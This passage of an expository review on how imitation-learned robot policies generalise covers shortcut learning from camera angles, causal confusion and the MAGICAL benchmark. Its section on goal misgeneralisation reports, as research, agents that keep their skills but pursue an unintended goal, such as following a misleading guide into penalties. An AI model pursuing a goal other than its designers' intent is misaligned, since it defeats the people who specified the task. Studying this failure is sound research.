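| 1 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 |

With one environment, a policy that never failed in training is guaranteed a cost of at most 1.63, which is no guarantee because the cost cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 environments, such a policy is guaranteed an average cost of at most 0.066, or a success rate of at least 93.4 per cent if each run either succeeds or fails. Moving the distribution makes the guarantee a little weaker. With 1,000 environments, a KL term of 10 raises the added cost from 0.066 to 0.097.

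Ren and colleagues tried the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up mugs. They first cloned 300 demonstrated grasps, five in each of 60 environments, and the cloned policies succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time in new environments. They then ran the policies in 500 further environments, each with its own mug and starting position, and adjusted the distribution to minimise the bound. The final bound guaranteed a success rate of 93.0 per cent, and the measured rate in 500 test environments was 98.4 per cent.

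The N in the formula counts environments, not demonstrations or runs, so ten thousand runs in one kitchen still give N = 1. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the new environments come from a different distribution, as when a policy moves from simulation to a real arm. In a box-pushing task, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee of 88.8 per cent success, but three sets of trials on a real arm had success rates of 80.0, 86.7 and 93.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues suspect that the real camera's imperfect depth images and small differences in physics caused the shortfall in the first two sets, though with only 15 boxes per set it could also be due to chance.

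To compute C_S, a program has to score every run, so someone must write down what counts as success. In the mug task, success means that the gripper lifts the mug's centre of mass by ten centimetres without its palm touching the mug. The engineers therefore supply the intention through the cost function, and the method does not recover it from the demonstrations.

A policy trained in one environment may still work elsewhere, because the bound is only an upper limit. A learner that favoured the "any block" rule from the start would handle yellow circles after ten demonstrations with a red square. Its success would come from that prior preference, so it matters which rules real learners prefer.

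### Which rule a learner picks

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a direct test of an agent's preference between colour and shape. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. In the arena, this would correspond to following the red rule over the square rule. The experiment covers only one kind of network and one pair of objects, but it shows that a learner can have a strong preference that its training did not require.

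*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account for imitation learning. It divides what a robot observes into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera angle and the background. A policy takes a shortcut if its actions depend on v, and it can learn to do so whenever u and v are correlated in the training data.

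Large robot datasets provide many such opportunities because they combine recordings from separate laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. The best-known, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks overlapped between them. They also instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different sub-datasets, so the policies most likely responded to scenery that matched the Coke sub-dataset by performing the task demonstrated there.

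#### How strong the correlation is

Suppose laboratories A and B contribute equal amounts of data and have no tasks or camera angles in common. Within each laboratory, tasks and angles vary independently. The task and the camera angle each reveal which laboratory made the recording, and this is the only information they share. Since the two laboratories are equally likely, the mutual information I(u, v) between task and angle is 1 bit.

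Xing and colleagues compare this with the total variety in the data, using the normalised quantity

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / [ H(u) + H(v) ].

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor. Specifying the task takes one bit for the laboratory, plus the average entropy of the tasks within a laboratory, and the same goes for the angle. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories (tasks in A, tasks in B, angles in A, angles in B), then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

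Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

When each laboratory has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle identifies the task completely. When each laboratory has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 4/12, or one third.

The camera angle identifies the laboratory in both cases, but how useful that is to a policy differs. With C = 8, the angle narrows eight possible tasks down to four, and the policy has to use something else, ideally the instruction, to choose among them. This encourages the policy to learn what the instruction means, but it could still use the angle to identify the laboratory and the instruction only for the remaining choice. The formula measures how much the data encourage a policy to rely on the angle, not whether a particular policy does so.

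Xing and colleagues give a second formula, for laboratories that share some tasks or angles. It sets an upper limit on the correlation, and this limit falls to zero when the laboratories share everything. As stated, the limit is too low, because the formula does not account for how often each task and angle occurs. Suppose both laboratories use the same two cameras and two tasks, but A uses the left camera and records the mug task 99 per cent of the time each, while B favours the right camera and the bowl task to the same degree. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the true value of Ī is about 0.86. Laboratories therefore cannot remove the correlation by adding only a few recordings of each other's tasks and angles.

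Xing and colleagues suggest that when the camera angle and the instruction both predict the right action, a policy relies on the camera angle because networks tend to rely on factors that vary more widely between sub-datasets. They illustrate this with a linear model. Suppose the correct action y is +1 or −1, the instruction is u = y, and the camera angle is v = 3y. If training starts with both weights at zero, gradient descent settles on the prediction 0.1u + 0.3v, which is perfect on the training data. If the robot then receives the instruction u = 1 with the other camera angle, v = −3, the prediction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is close to the wrong task's action of −1. In Open X-Embodiment, instructions from different sub-datasets resemble each other much more than the images do, so the model fits the observed reliance on images. A real policy is far from linear, however, so the example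 provides an intuition rather than a proof.

#### The camera experiments

Xing and colleagues tested the account on LIBERO-Spatial, the suite in which a simulated arm puts a bowl on a plate. They removed the second, identical bowl, so that each task was defined by where the remaining bowl started. They divided the demonstrations into two groups, A and B, with different starting positions for the bowl and different ranges of camera angles. For each task, they filmed LIBERO's 50 original demonstrations from four random angles within the group's range, which gave 200 demonstrations.

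The test swapped the pairings, showing group A's bowl positions from group B's camera angles and vice versa. The researchers recorded both the success rate and a shortcut score. For the shortcut score, people watched a video of every run and gave it 1 if the robot clearly went for the bowl position paired with that camera angle in training, 0 if it tried to do the right task, however clumsily, and 0.5 if they could not tell.

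They trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which has no language input; MiniVLA, a VLA model with under a billion parameters; and π₀, a larger VLA model already trained on a lot of robot data. In the worst conditions, all three relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the range of angles within each group, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut score and eventually led to some successes. The shortcut score fell first, so a policy could aim at the right bowl position for some time before it managed the task. Using more bowl positions helped the two VLA models but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it received no language instruction.

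In one case, more variety also lowered performance. The researchers increased the camera angles from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own angle. MiniVLA's success rate in the swapped test dropped to zero because each angle now identified a single task.

These experiments show that the structure of a dataset can cause a shortcut. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers searched for the range of angles in which each policy's behaviour changed. They also used different settings for different policies, so the results can't be used to rank the three.

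The real-robot version used one arm and two cameras. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the arm put a bag of tissues on a plate, and in 20 filmed by the right camera it did the same with a bag of snacks. Both bags were on the table throughout, so only the instruction and the camera distinguished the tasks. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀ on these recordings and then swapped the cameras.

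| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more interesting remedy, because the robot still had no demonstration of the tissues from the right or the snacks from the left. Seeing one object from both sides was apparently enough to stop it treating the camera angle as part of the instruction. The computer-generated views filled in the missing combinations directly. Each condition had only ten trials, so the gap between 55 and 75 per cent may be due to chance, though the improvement from 20 to 75 per cent probably is not.

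In a related experiment, the researchers digitally swapped objects between scenes, pasting a watermelon where a banana had been. This also made π₀ less likely to do the wrong task, in simulation and on the real arm.

#### The learner matters too

Models trained on the same demonstrations can generalise differently. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLA models on identical data in which a simulated robot moved a cube to the left in front of a brown background and to the right in front of a white one, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. SmolVLA, a small model with prior training on robot actions, never followed the background. A version of the same model whose action-producing part started from random weights followed it every time. Both had succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs with the original pairings, so an ordinary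 score would not have distinguished them. Prior robot training does not always prevent a model from following the background, however, because π₀ has plenty of it and also did so every time.

Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called task scrubbing. They train an extra network to identify the task from the image features, and train the policy's visual part to make that identification fail, so that the instruction becomes a more reliable cue to the task than the image features. On the LIBERO camera test, this raised π₀'s success rate in the swapped condition from 0 to 48 per cent and cut its attempts at the wrong task from 99 per cent to none. However, they chose the strength of the scrubbing for each model based on its performance in swapped conditions, which someone who did not know which cue would change could not do.

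*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an encoder on pairs of clips that show the same movements with different camera angles, backgrounds or image quality, so that it learns to represent what the clips have in common. The policy then learns to predict this representation for the near future and bases its actions on the prediction. In a similar camera-swapping test, success rose from 0 to 58 per cent, and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05.

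All these remedies depend on a person's judgement about what the task is. Xing and colleagues decided that the camera angle was irrelevant and generated new angles. Kim and colleagues chose which alterations should make no difference, and Gerigk and colleagues assumed that the instruction, not the scenery, should identify the task. These choices are sensible for those tasks. But applying the same approach to the arena by recolouring the blocks at random would exclude the red rule, which would be a mistake if the demonstrator wanted the red ones.

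### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave an earlier statement of the problem, for cues that the demonstrator's own actions produce. Its example is a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy cloned from dashboard-camera recordings can predict braking very accurately from the light. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after the policy brakes. The policy would drive better if the dashboard were covered during training.

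De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observations in several standard tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that could not, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

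Unlike the camera shortcut, this error can appear without any change of setting. As soon as the policy takes control, its own behaviour breaks the correlation, so running it in the demonstration environment may be enough to expose the problem. That test does not reveal the camera shortcut, because the camera is still in the same place.

One solution is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its n inputs, and then find out which of the 2ⁿ subsets works. This can be done by asking the expert about states where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. Both methods need information from outside the original recordings to choose a subset.

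Researchers now use the term more widely. *CIVIL* (2025) applies it to a robot that learns to make coffee with the cup always beside a bowl, and so may look for the bowl to find the cup. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed brake-light failures not to confusion about causes but to the shift in inputs that occurs when a policy's actions affect what it later observes. The same paper notes that remedies so far have been specific to each case, except for the expensive one of repeatedly consulting the expert, as DAgger does.

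### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

A policy that fails in a new setting may have lost the ability to do anything useful there, or it may still be just as skilful but pursue something the demonstrator did not want. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second *goal misgeneralisation*. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end, dodging enemies and obstacles on the way. The reward was correct throughout training, but an agent that learned to go right earned as much of it as one that learned to get the coin.

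Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, and Shah and colleagues extended the idea to any kind of learning system. One of their examples shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a guide that knew the order often accompanied it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Because the agent had learned to copy the guide rather than find the right order, it did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see the penalties.

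Shah and colleagues set three conditions for calling something goal misgeneralisation. The system must do well in training and badly in the new setting. It must visibly keep its abilities there. And it must be performing some non-trivial task other than the intended one almost perfectly. These conditions describe behaviour, so a system can meet them without representing a goal internally or wanting anything. Shah and colleagues built many of their examples on purpose, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

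The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. A better world model should make the agent more competent in new settings, but if its reward model is wrong, it also becomes better at achieving the wrong thing.

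Training in varied settings does not always remove a wrong goal, because a failure that occurs only in rare settings hardly lowers the average score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal. Methods that aim to minimise the worst shortfall from the best achievable score, instead of maximising the average score, were less prone to this problem but did not always prevent it.

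In practice the two failures are often hard to separate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that pursuing the wrong goal may cause a loss of competence. In the arena, for example, a robot that follows the red rule finds nothing to push when the only block is yellow, so it may wander or stop. An observer would think it had forgotten how to push blocks.

### What a test must record

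A test has to give the policy something wrong to pursue if it is to reveal a wrong goal. In the arena, this means putting out a red circle and a yellow square together and noting which one the robot goes for. The camera-swapping tests also do this, because each camera angle points towards a specific wrong action. If a test only makes the scene unfamiliar, a failure is much harder to interpret.

The record must then include what the policy did as well as whether it succeeded. On the LIBERO camera test with the largest difference between angles, Gerigk and colleagues counted a run as a shortcut if the gripper, when it first closed, was nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one. Three of their models, without task scrubbing, gave these results:

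| Model | Success, original pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Went for the wrong bowl position |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision–language backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |

All three models had low success rates in the swapped condition. π₀ almost always went for the wrong position, so its main problem was doing the wrong task. SmolVLA never went for the wrong position, so it seems to have lost some of its ability to carry out the task from a new angle. Judging this also requires the success rates with the original pairings, since a model that could not do the task there had no ability to lose.

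The third model's 45 per cent is harder to interpret because a gripper that closed at random would be nearer to the wrong position about half the time. The figure therefore need not mean that the model followed the camera. Langosco and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. They measured how often this happens when the coin is invisible. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than that baseline, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

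It also helps to move the starting point and the target separately. If only the target moves and the robot goes to the old location, it may be steering towards that location or replaying the recorded movements, and its path looks the same either way. If the starting point moves as well, a robot that steers by coordinates still arrives at the old location, while one that replays movements ends up somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues used this difference in a small grid world to test a formal criterion for whether a path is better explained by the pursuit of some target square or by an arbitrary rule for moving. The criterion gave paths to the old target a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when started elsewhere. The calculation must cover every possible goal, which is feasible when the goals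 are squares on a grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

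## The MAGICAL benchmark: demonstrations in one setting, tests in many

Before 2020, researchers who wanted to know whether an imitator could cope with a changed setting usually adapted an existing task. Justin Fu and colleagues, for example, took demonstrations from Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, and disabled two of its legs for the test. Toyer and colleagues criticised this approach because each paper improvised its own test, and because the goal in most of these tasks is just to run forward, so there is little about the demonstrator's intention that an imitator could misunderstand.

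Their benchmark, MAGICAL, has eight tasks, all set in a square two-dimensional arena, and up to seven test variants of each.

### How a task is put together

A task consists of a scoring function S, one demonstration variant (the setting in which people record the demonstrations) and a set of test variants. Each variant specifies

v = (p₀, p_ρ, H).

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a starting state from the distribution p₀ and physical constants ρ, such as friction and motor strength, from the distribution p_ρ. The starting state includes the robot's position and the position, colour and shape of everything else. The robot cannot observe ρ, so it can only detect weak motors from how far it moves.

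The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. It is the same for every variant of a task, and no episode ends early. Toyer and colleagues fixed the length to prevent early endings from leaking information about the goal. If the simulator stopped as soon as the block reached the corner, a method that practises in the environment, such as GAIL, could learn the goal from which actions ended the episode.

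The scoring function takes the record of a whole episode and returns a number from 0 to 1. A robot that does nothing gets 0 and a perfect demonstrator gets 1. Researchers can therefore average scores across tasks, although a middling score means different things in different tasks. In MakeLine, where the robot has to line up all the blocks, 0.5 means exactly one block is out of line. In MoveToRegion, where it only has to drive to a coloured rectangle, each episode scores 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 means half the episodes succeeded.

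At each step, the robot receives the latest four colour images of the arena, each 96 pixels square. At eight steps a second, these cover about half a second of history. The robot has 18 actions, which combine three choices of forward motion, three of turning, and two for the gripper. Toyer and colleagues kept the actions simple so that people could record demonstrations with a keyboard.

| Task | Goal | Steps |
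|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push a block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 80 |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the coloured region and stay there | 40 |
| MatchRegions | Push all the blocks of the region's colour into it, and no others | 120 |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 180 |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block that is already in the region, and push it in too | 100 |
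| FixColour | Find the one block whose colour differs from its region's, and push it out | 60 |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 320 |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 320 |

The tasks share skills such as pushing blocks and recognising colours, so a method could in principle apply what it learns on one task to another. The designers also wanted existing algorithms to be able to solve every demonstration variant, so that generalisation would be the hard part. They only partly achieved this, since neither BC nor GAIL scored above 0.2 on ClusterColour even in the demonstration setting.

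### The seven test variants

| Variant | What changes | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Positions and angles, by up to 5% of the possible range | The policy repeats memorised movements |
| Layout | All positions and angles, at random, and the size of the regions | The policy depends on where things stood |
| Colour | The colours of blocks and regions | The policy relies on colour where it is irrelevant, or ignores it where it matters |
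| Shape | The shapes of blocks | The same, for shape |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks, and also their shapes, colours and positions | The policy cannot handle a larger or smaller problem |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | The policy's movements suit only one set of physics |
| All | Everything that can change in that task | Any of the above |

Some combinations of task and variant would make no sense. MoveToRegion has no blocks, so it has no Shape or CountPlus variant. MoveToCorner has no Layout variant because starting the block in a random place would make the goal ambiguous. The demonstrator might have meant the top left corner, or the corner opposite wherever the block started.

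CountPlus is a weaker test of whether a policy can cope with an extra block than its name suggests, because it changes four features together. A policy that already fails on Layout will probably fail on CountPlus even if it can cope with the extra block.

*Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) provides each variant of each task as a separate Gym environment, so researchers can run existing imitation programs on the suite with few changes.

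### One task in detail

In MatchRegions, the arena contains a coloured region and blocks of several colours. Let T be the set of blocks that match the region, D the set of blocks that don't, and R the set of blocks inside the region when the episode ends. The score is

S = ( |T ∩ R| / |T| ) × ( 1 − |D ∩ R| / |R| ).

The first factor is the share of matching blocks that the robot delivered. The second is a penalty for delivering the wrong ones.

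Suppose the region is red and the arena has three red blocks and two blue ones. A robot that pushes in two red blocks and one blue one gets 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. A robot that pushes in all five blocks gets 1 × 3/5, or 0.6, even though it ignores colour. An average of 0.6 could come from a robot that sorts perfectly in six episodes out of ten and does nothing in the rest, or from one that pushes in all five blocks every time.

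These are the scores of BC and GAIL on this task. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Variant | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Jitter | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Dynamics | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Shape | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Colour | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.10 |
| Layout | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
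| CountPlus | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| All | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |

Judging by the first row alone, GAIL had nearly mastered the task. It also coped well with small shifts, altered friction and new shapes, where the demonstrated movements still more or less work. Those movements fail when the blocks are somewhere else or when new colours change which blocks belong in the region. GAIL's scores on those variants fell to between 0.14 and 0.31.

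### The experiment

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task themselves, deliberately using several strategies. In ClusterColour, for example, they built the clusters in different places and orders. Each training run used 10 of the 25, chosen at random. They trained every method five times on each task, ran each trained policy 100 times on each variant, and averaged the scores.

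All the policies were small convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. GAIL also had a million steps of practice. The main versions of both methods used *augmentation*, which means training on copies of the images that have been randomly and slightly shifted, rotated, recoloured or speckled with noise. For GAIL, only the classifier received the altered images, because training became unstable when the policy received them too. The comparison also included WGAIL-GP, a version of GAIL with a different measure of the gap between learner and demonstrator.

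The average scores over all tasks were as follows.

| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, fixed view of the arena | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, no shifts or rotations | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| BC, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
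| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, fixed view of the arena | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| WGAIL-GP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

GAIL beat BC in every column except Colour.

These averages include tasks that a method had not learned to begin with, and low test scores on those tasks are not evidence of overfitting. The columns also cover slightly different tasks, since not every task has every variant. A fairer picture comes from the five tasks on which GAIL scored above 0.9 in the demonstration setting: MoveToCorner, MoveToRegion, MatchRegions, FindDupe and FixColour. On the variants available for those tasks, its average scores were:

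| Demonstration | Dynamics | Shape | Jitter | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Where GAIL had clearly learned the demonstrated task, its score fell very little with slightly different physics, new shapes or small shifts, but by more than half with new colours or a new layout.

### Position

The robot's movements showed the dependence on position. On FixColour, it drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. On MoveToCorner and FindDupe, it sometimes drove past the side of a block that had shifted only slightly.

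Augmentation made a large difference to scores on the Jitter variant, which is meant to catch memorised action sequences. On FindDupe, BC without augmentation scored 0.94 in the demonstration setting and 0.38 when everything moved by up to 5 per cent. With augmentation, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Training on shifted and rotated images presumably taught the policy to correct for small displacements, as Toyer and colleagues suggest. Augmentation did not help with the large displacements in the Layout variant of the same task, where BC scored 0.06 without it and 0.04 with it.

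MoveToRegion was the exception, with a Layout score of 0.71 for GAIL. The task requires no pushing, and a robot that can see the region only has to drive towards it.

### Colour and shape

Toyer and colleagues were surprised that both methods did worse with new colours than with new shapes. The robot often froze or moved in the wrong direction when an object had an unfamiliar colour. In most tasks where shape didn't matter, it had no trouble reaching and pushing blocks of any shape.

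The two columns are not quite comparable, however, because colour determines what the robot should do in four of the eight tasks and shape in only two. In ClusterShape, where shape matters, GAIL fell from 0.44 to 0.01 when the shapes changed, so the methods handled new shapes well mainly in tasks where they could ignore shape.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the right behaviour stays the same when colour or shape changes. MoveToRegion's Colour variant changes only the region's colour, yet GAIL's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.40. In MoveToCorner, where neither colour nor shape matters, GAIL scored 0.78 with new colours and 0.95 with new shapes, while BC scored 0.96 and 0.97. New colours were therefore a problem even where colour was irrelevant, but the severity depended on both the method and the task.

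People seem to find this kind of transfer easy. Toyer and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Barnat, Klein and Meltzoff in which 14-month-old infants imitated an adult's actions with an object even when the object's colour and shape, or the look of the room, had changed.

### Augmentation

Recolouring the training images did not fix the colour problem. Almost all of the benefit of augmentation for BC came from the shifts and rotations. Removing only those lowered BC's average scores nearly as much as removing all augmentation.

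The small size of the colour changes may explain this. Each one rotated the hue of the whole image by at most 0.15 radians, or less than 9 degrees, so a red block became a slightly different red but never yellow. The shifts were also small, at up to 5 per cent of the image, and they helped with Jitter but barely affected Layout. The augmentations thus protected the policies against changes roughly as large as the ones they introduced.

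### The robot's view

In the default *egocentric* view, the camera moves with the robot, so the robot is always at the same point in the image and facing the same way. Toyer and colleagues also trained policies with an *allocentric* view, in which a fixed camera shows the whole arena. They concluded that the fixed view did not help on most tasks and sometimes made performance worse, especially when objects moved.

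On MoveToRegion, policies with the egocentric view tended to turn in one direction until the region was in the centre of the image and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. With the fixed view, the robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner if the region had moved.

GAIL's scores on this task suggest that the egocentric view also had a cost:

| View | Demonstration | Layout | Colour |
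|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

With the fixed view, a new colour hardly affected GAIL's performance, but it did badly when the region moved. With the egocentric view, it succeeded in most new positions but often failed in a new colour. The scores suggest that the fixed-view policy drove to a memorised spot on the floor, while the egocentric policy had to recognise the region in order to turn towards it. Both policies had a perfect score in the demonstration setting, and averaging their Layout and Colour scores would also have put them almost level, at 0.56 and 0.52.

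### Training on all the tasks together

A network that learns eight tasks sees more colours and arrangements than one that learns a single task, so it might learn that blocks come in many colours. Toyer and colleagues tested this by sharing every layer except the last across tasks. BC improved on FixColour, from 0.62 to 0.76 in the demonstration setting and from 0.45 to 0.61 on Jitter. But its scores with new colours fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner and from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe. The policy may have been using colour to identify the task, which would resemble the camera-angle shortcut in mixed robot datasets.

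Joint training lowered GAIL's average score even in the demonstration setting, from 0.72 to 0.37, so its low test scores are hard to interpret. Each training batch stayed the same size but covered eight tasks, so each task received about an eighth of the usual data. Longer training might have given a different result.

### What the reviewers said

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews with the reply from Toyer and colleagues. The reviewers generally liked the idea of the benchmark, and one called it "sorely needed", but several of their objections affect how to interpret the results.

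One reviewer pointed out that BC and GAIL assume the test environment works the same way as the training environment, so "of course" they would fail when it did not. Toyer and colleagues accepted this and adopted the reviewer's term, "robust imitation learning", for what they were measuring. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help predict which changes will cause trouble. The assumption is equally false for Shape and Colour, yet GAIL kept nearly all of its score on Shape and lost most of it on Colour.

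The same reviewer asked for more methods, to show that the benchmark ranks algorithms sensibly. In response, Toyer and colleagues added the WGAIL-GP results and tried *apprenticeship learning*, which looks for a policy whose behaviour matches the demonstrator's on a set of measured features. They could not get it to work. It scored close to zero on every task except MoveToRegion, where it reached 0.51 in the demonstration setting. They suspect the features were the cause. The network that produced them was trained only on the demonstrator's images and did not always represent unfamiliar scenes correctly. The published comparison therefore does not show whether a method that infers the goal would generalise better than one that copies behaviour.

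Another reviewer thought the tasks were artificial, and questioned whether an algorithm that did well at pushing blocks would be any better at feeding a pet salamander, one of the household chores in the paper's introduction. The reviewer suggested that a new benchmark should be too hard for current methods, and that adding train and test versions to existing environments might be more useful than building a new one.

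Toyer and colleagues replied that they had made only the demonstration variants easy, and that existing methods failed on many of the test variants. They also argued that minor changes to the standard walking tasks would not be enough, because there are only so many ways to run in one direction. Both answers are reasonable, but neither addresses the salamander. The experiments don't show that success in this arena would carry over to a real house. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot find a block after someone has moved it in a bare square arena is unlikely to do better in a cluttered kitchen.

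#### Noise

The first reviewer also complained of a "huge level of noise" in the scores. For instance, GAIL averages 0.72 in the demonstration setting with a standard deviation of 0.35, which looks very uncertain.

Toyer and colleagues explained that these standard deviations pool all the tasks as well as all the training runs, so they mostly reflect how much the tasks differ in difficulty. GAIL's averages on the eight tasks range from 0.12 on ClusterColour to 1.00 on MoveToRegion. The standard deviation of those eight averages alone is 0.34, so variation between training runs adds almost nothing to the pooled figure of 0.35. Within a single task, the standard deviation is usually much smaller, as the MatchRegions scores show. The ± 0.35 is therefore not a margin of error on GAIL's average.

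Some combinations are noisy. GAIL scored 0.33 ± 0.19 on MakeLine, and without augmentation it scored 0.56 ± 0.36 on MoveToCorner. Too little training can also cause noise. In the preliminary results that accompanied the reply, GAIL scored 0.43 ± 0.37 on MoveToCorner after half a million steps, compared with 0.99 ± 0.01 after a million in the final paper.

The reviewer's underlying worry about computing time is also partly justified. One GAIL run took about ten hours, and a full evaluation on eight tasks needs 40 runs, or about 400 hours, though a machine could handle up to 16 runs in parallel. BC took about half an hour per run.

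A reviewer also objected that MAGICAL does not suit methods such as DAgger that query the demonstrator during training. The reviewer thought this understandable, since these methods query the demonstrator in so many different ways that a fair test would be hard to design. It is still a significant limit, because one sensible response to an ambiguous demonstration is to ask what the person meant.

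### Later work with the original tasks

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed follow-up. *Representation learning* takes the part of the network that processes images and trains it on another problem, such as predicting the next frame or reconstructing the current one, in the hope that it will learn generally useful features. The researchers tried five such methods on ten tasks from three benchmarks. Three of the tasks, MoveToRegion, MoveToCorner and MatchRegions, were from MAGICAL. For each of these, they used only five demonstrations, plus 150,000 steps in which the robot moved at random in the demonstration setting.

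They found that representation learning beat plain BC on average, but that well-tuned augmentation gave the same benefit more simply. They suggest that representation learning picks up the most conspicuous features of an image, while the right action often depends on small details. In MAGICAL, a few degrees' difference in heading can change the correct action from turning left to turning right.

The scores for individual variants are more interesting than the averages. The table compares augmented BC with the range of scores across the five methods when the researchers trained the image-processing layers before cloning the demonstrations.

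| Task and variant | BC with augmentation | With representation learning first |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToRegion, average of all variants | 0.74 | 0.81–0.83 |
| MoveToRegion, Colour | 0.54 | 0.97–1.00 |
| MoveToRegion, Layout | 0.64 | 0.44–0.52 |
| MatchRegions, average of all variants | 0.43 | 0.41–0.42 |
| MatchRegions, Colour | 0.53 | 0.66–0.71 |
| MatchRegions, Layout | 0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |

On MoveToRegion, all five methods almost eliminated the colour problem but made the robot worse at finding a region that had moved. The average score rose slightly, so neither change is visible in it. It is unclear why colour improved so much, since the extra images came from the demonstration setting and so contained no new colours. Part of the gain may only have reversed some harm from augmentation, because BC without augmentation scored 0.84 on the Colour variant. Toyer and colleagues had found a similar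 effect on this task, with Colour scores of 0.75 without augmentation and 0.60 with it.

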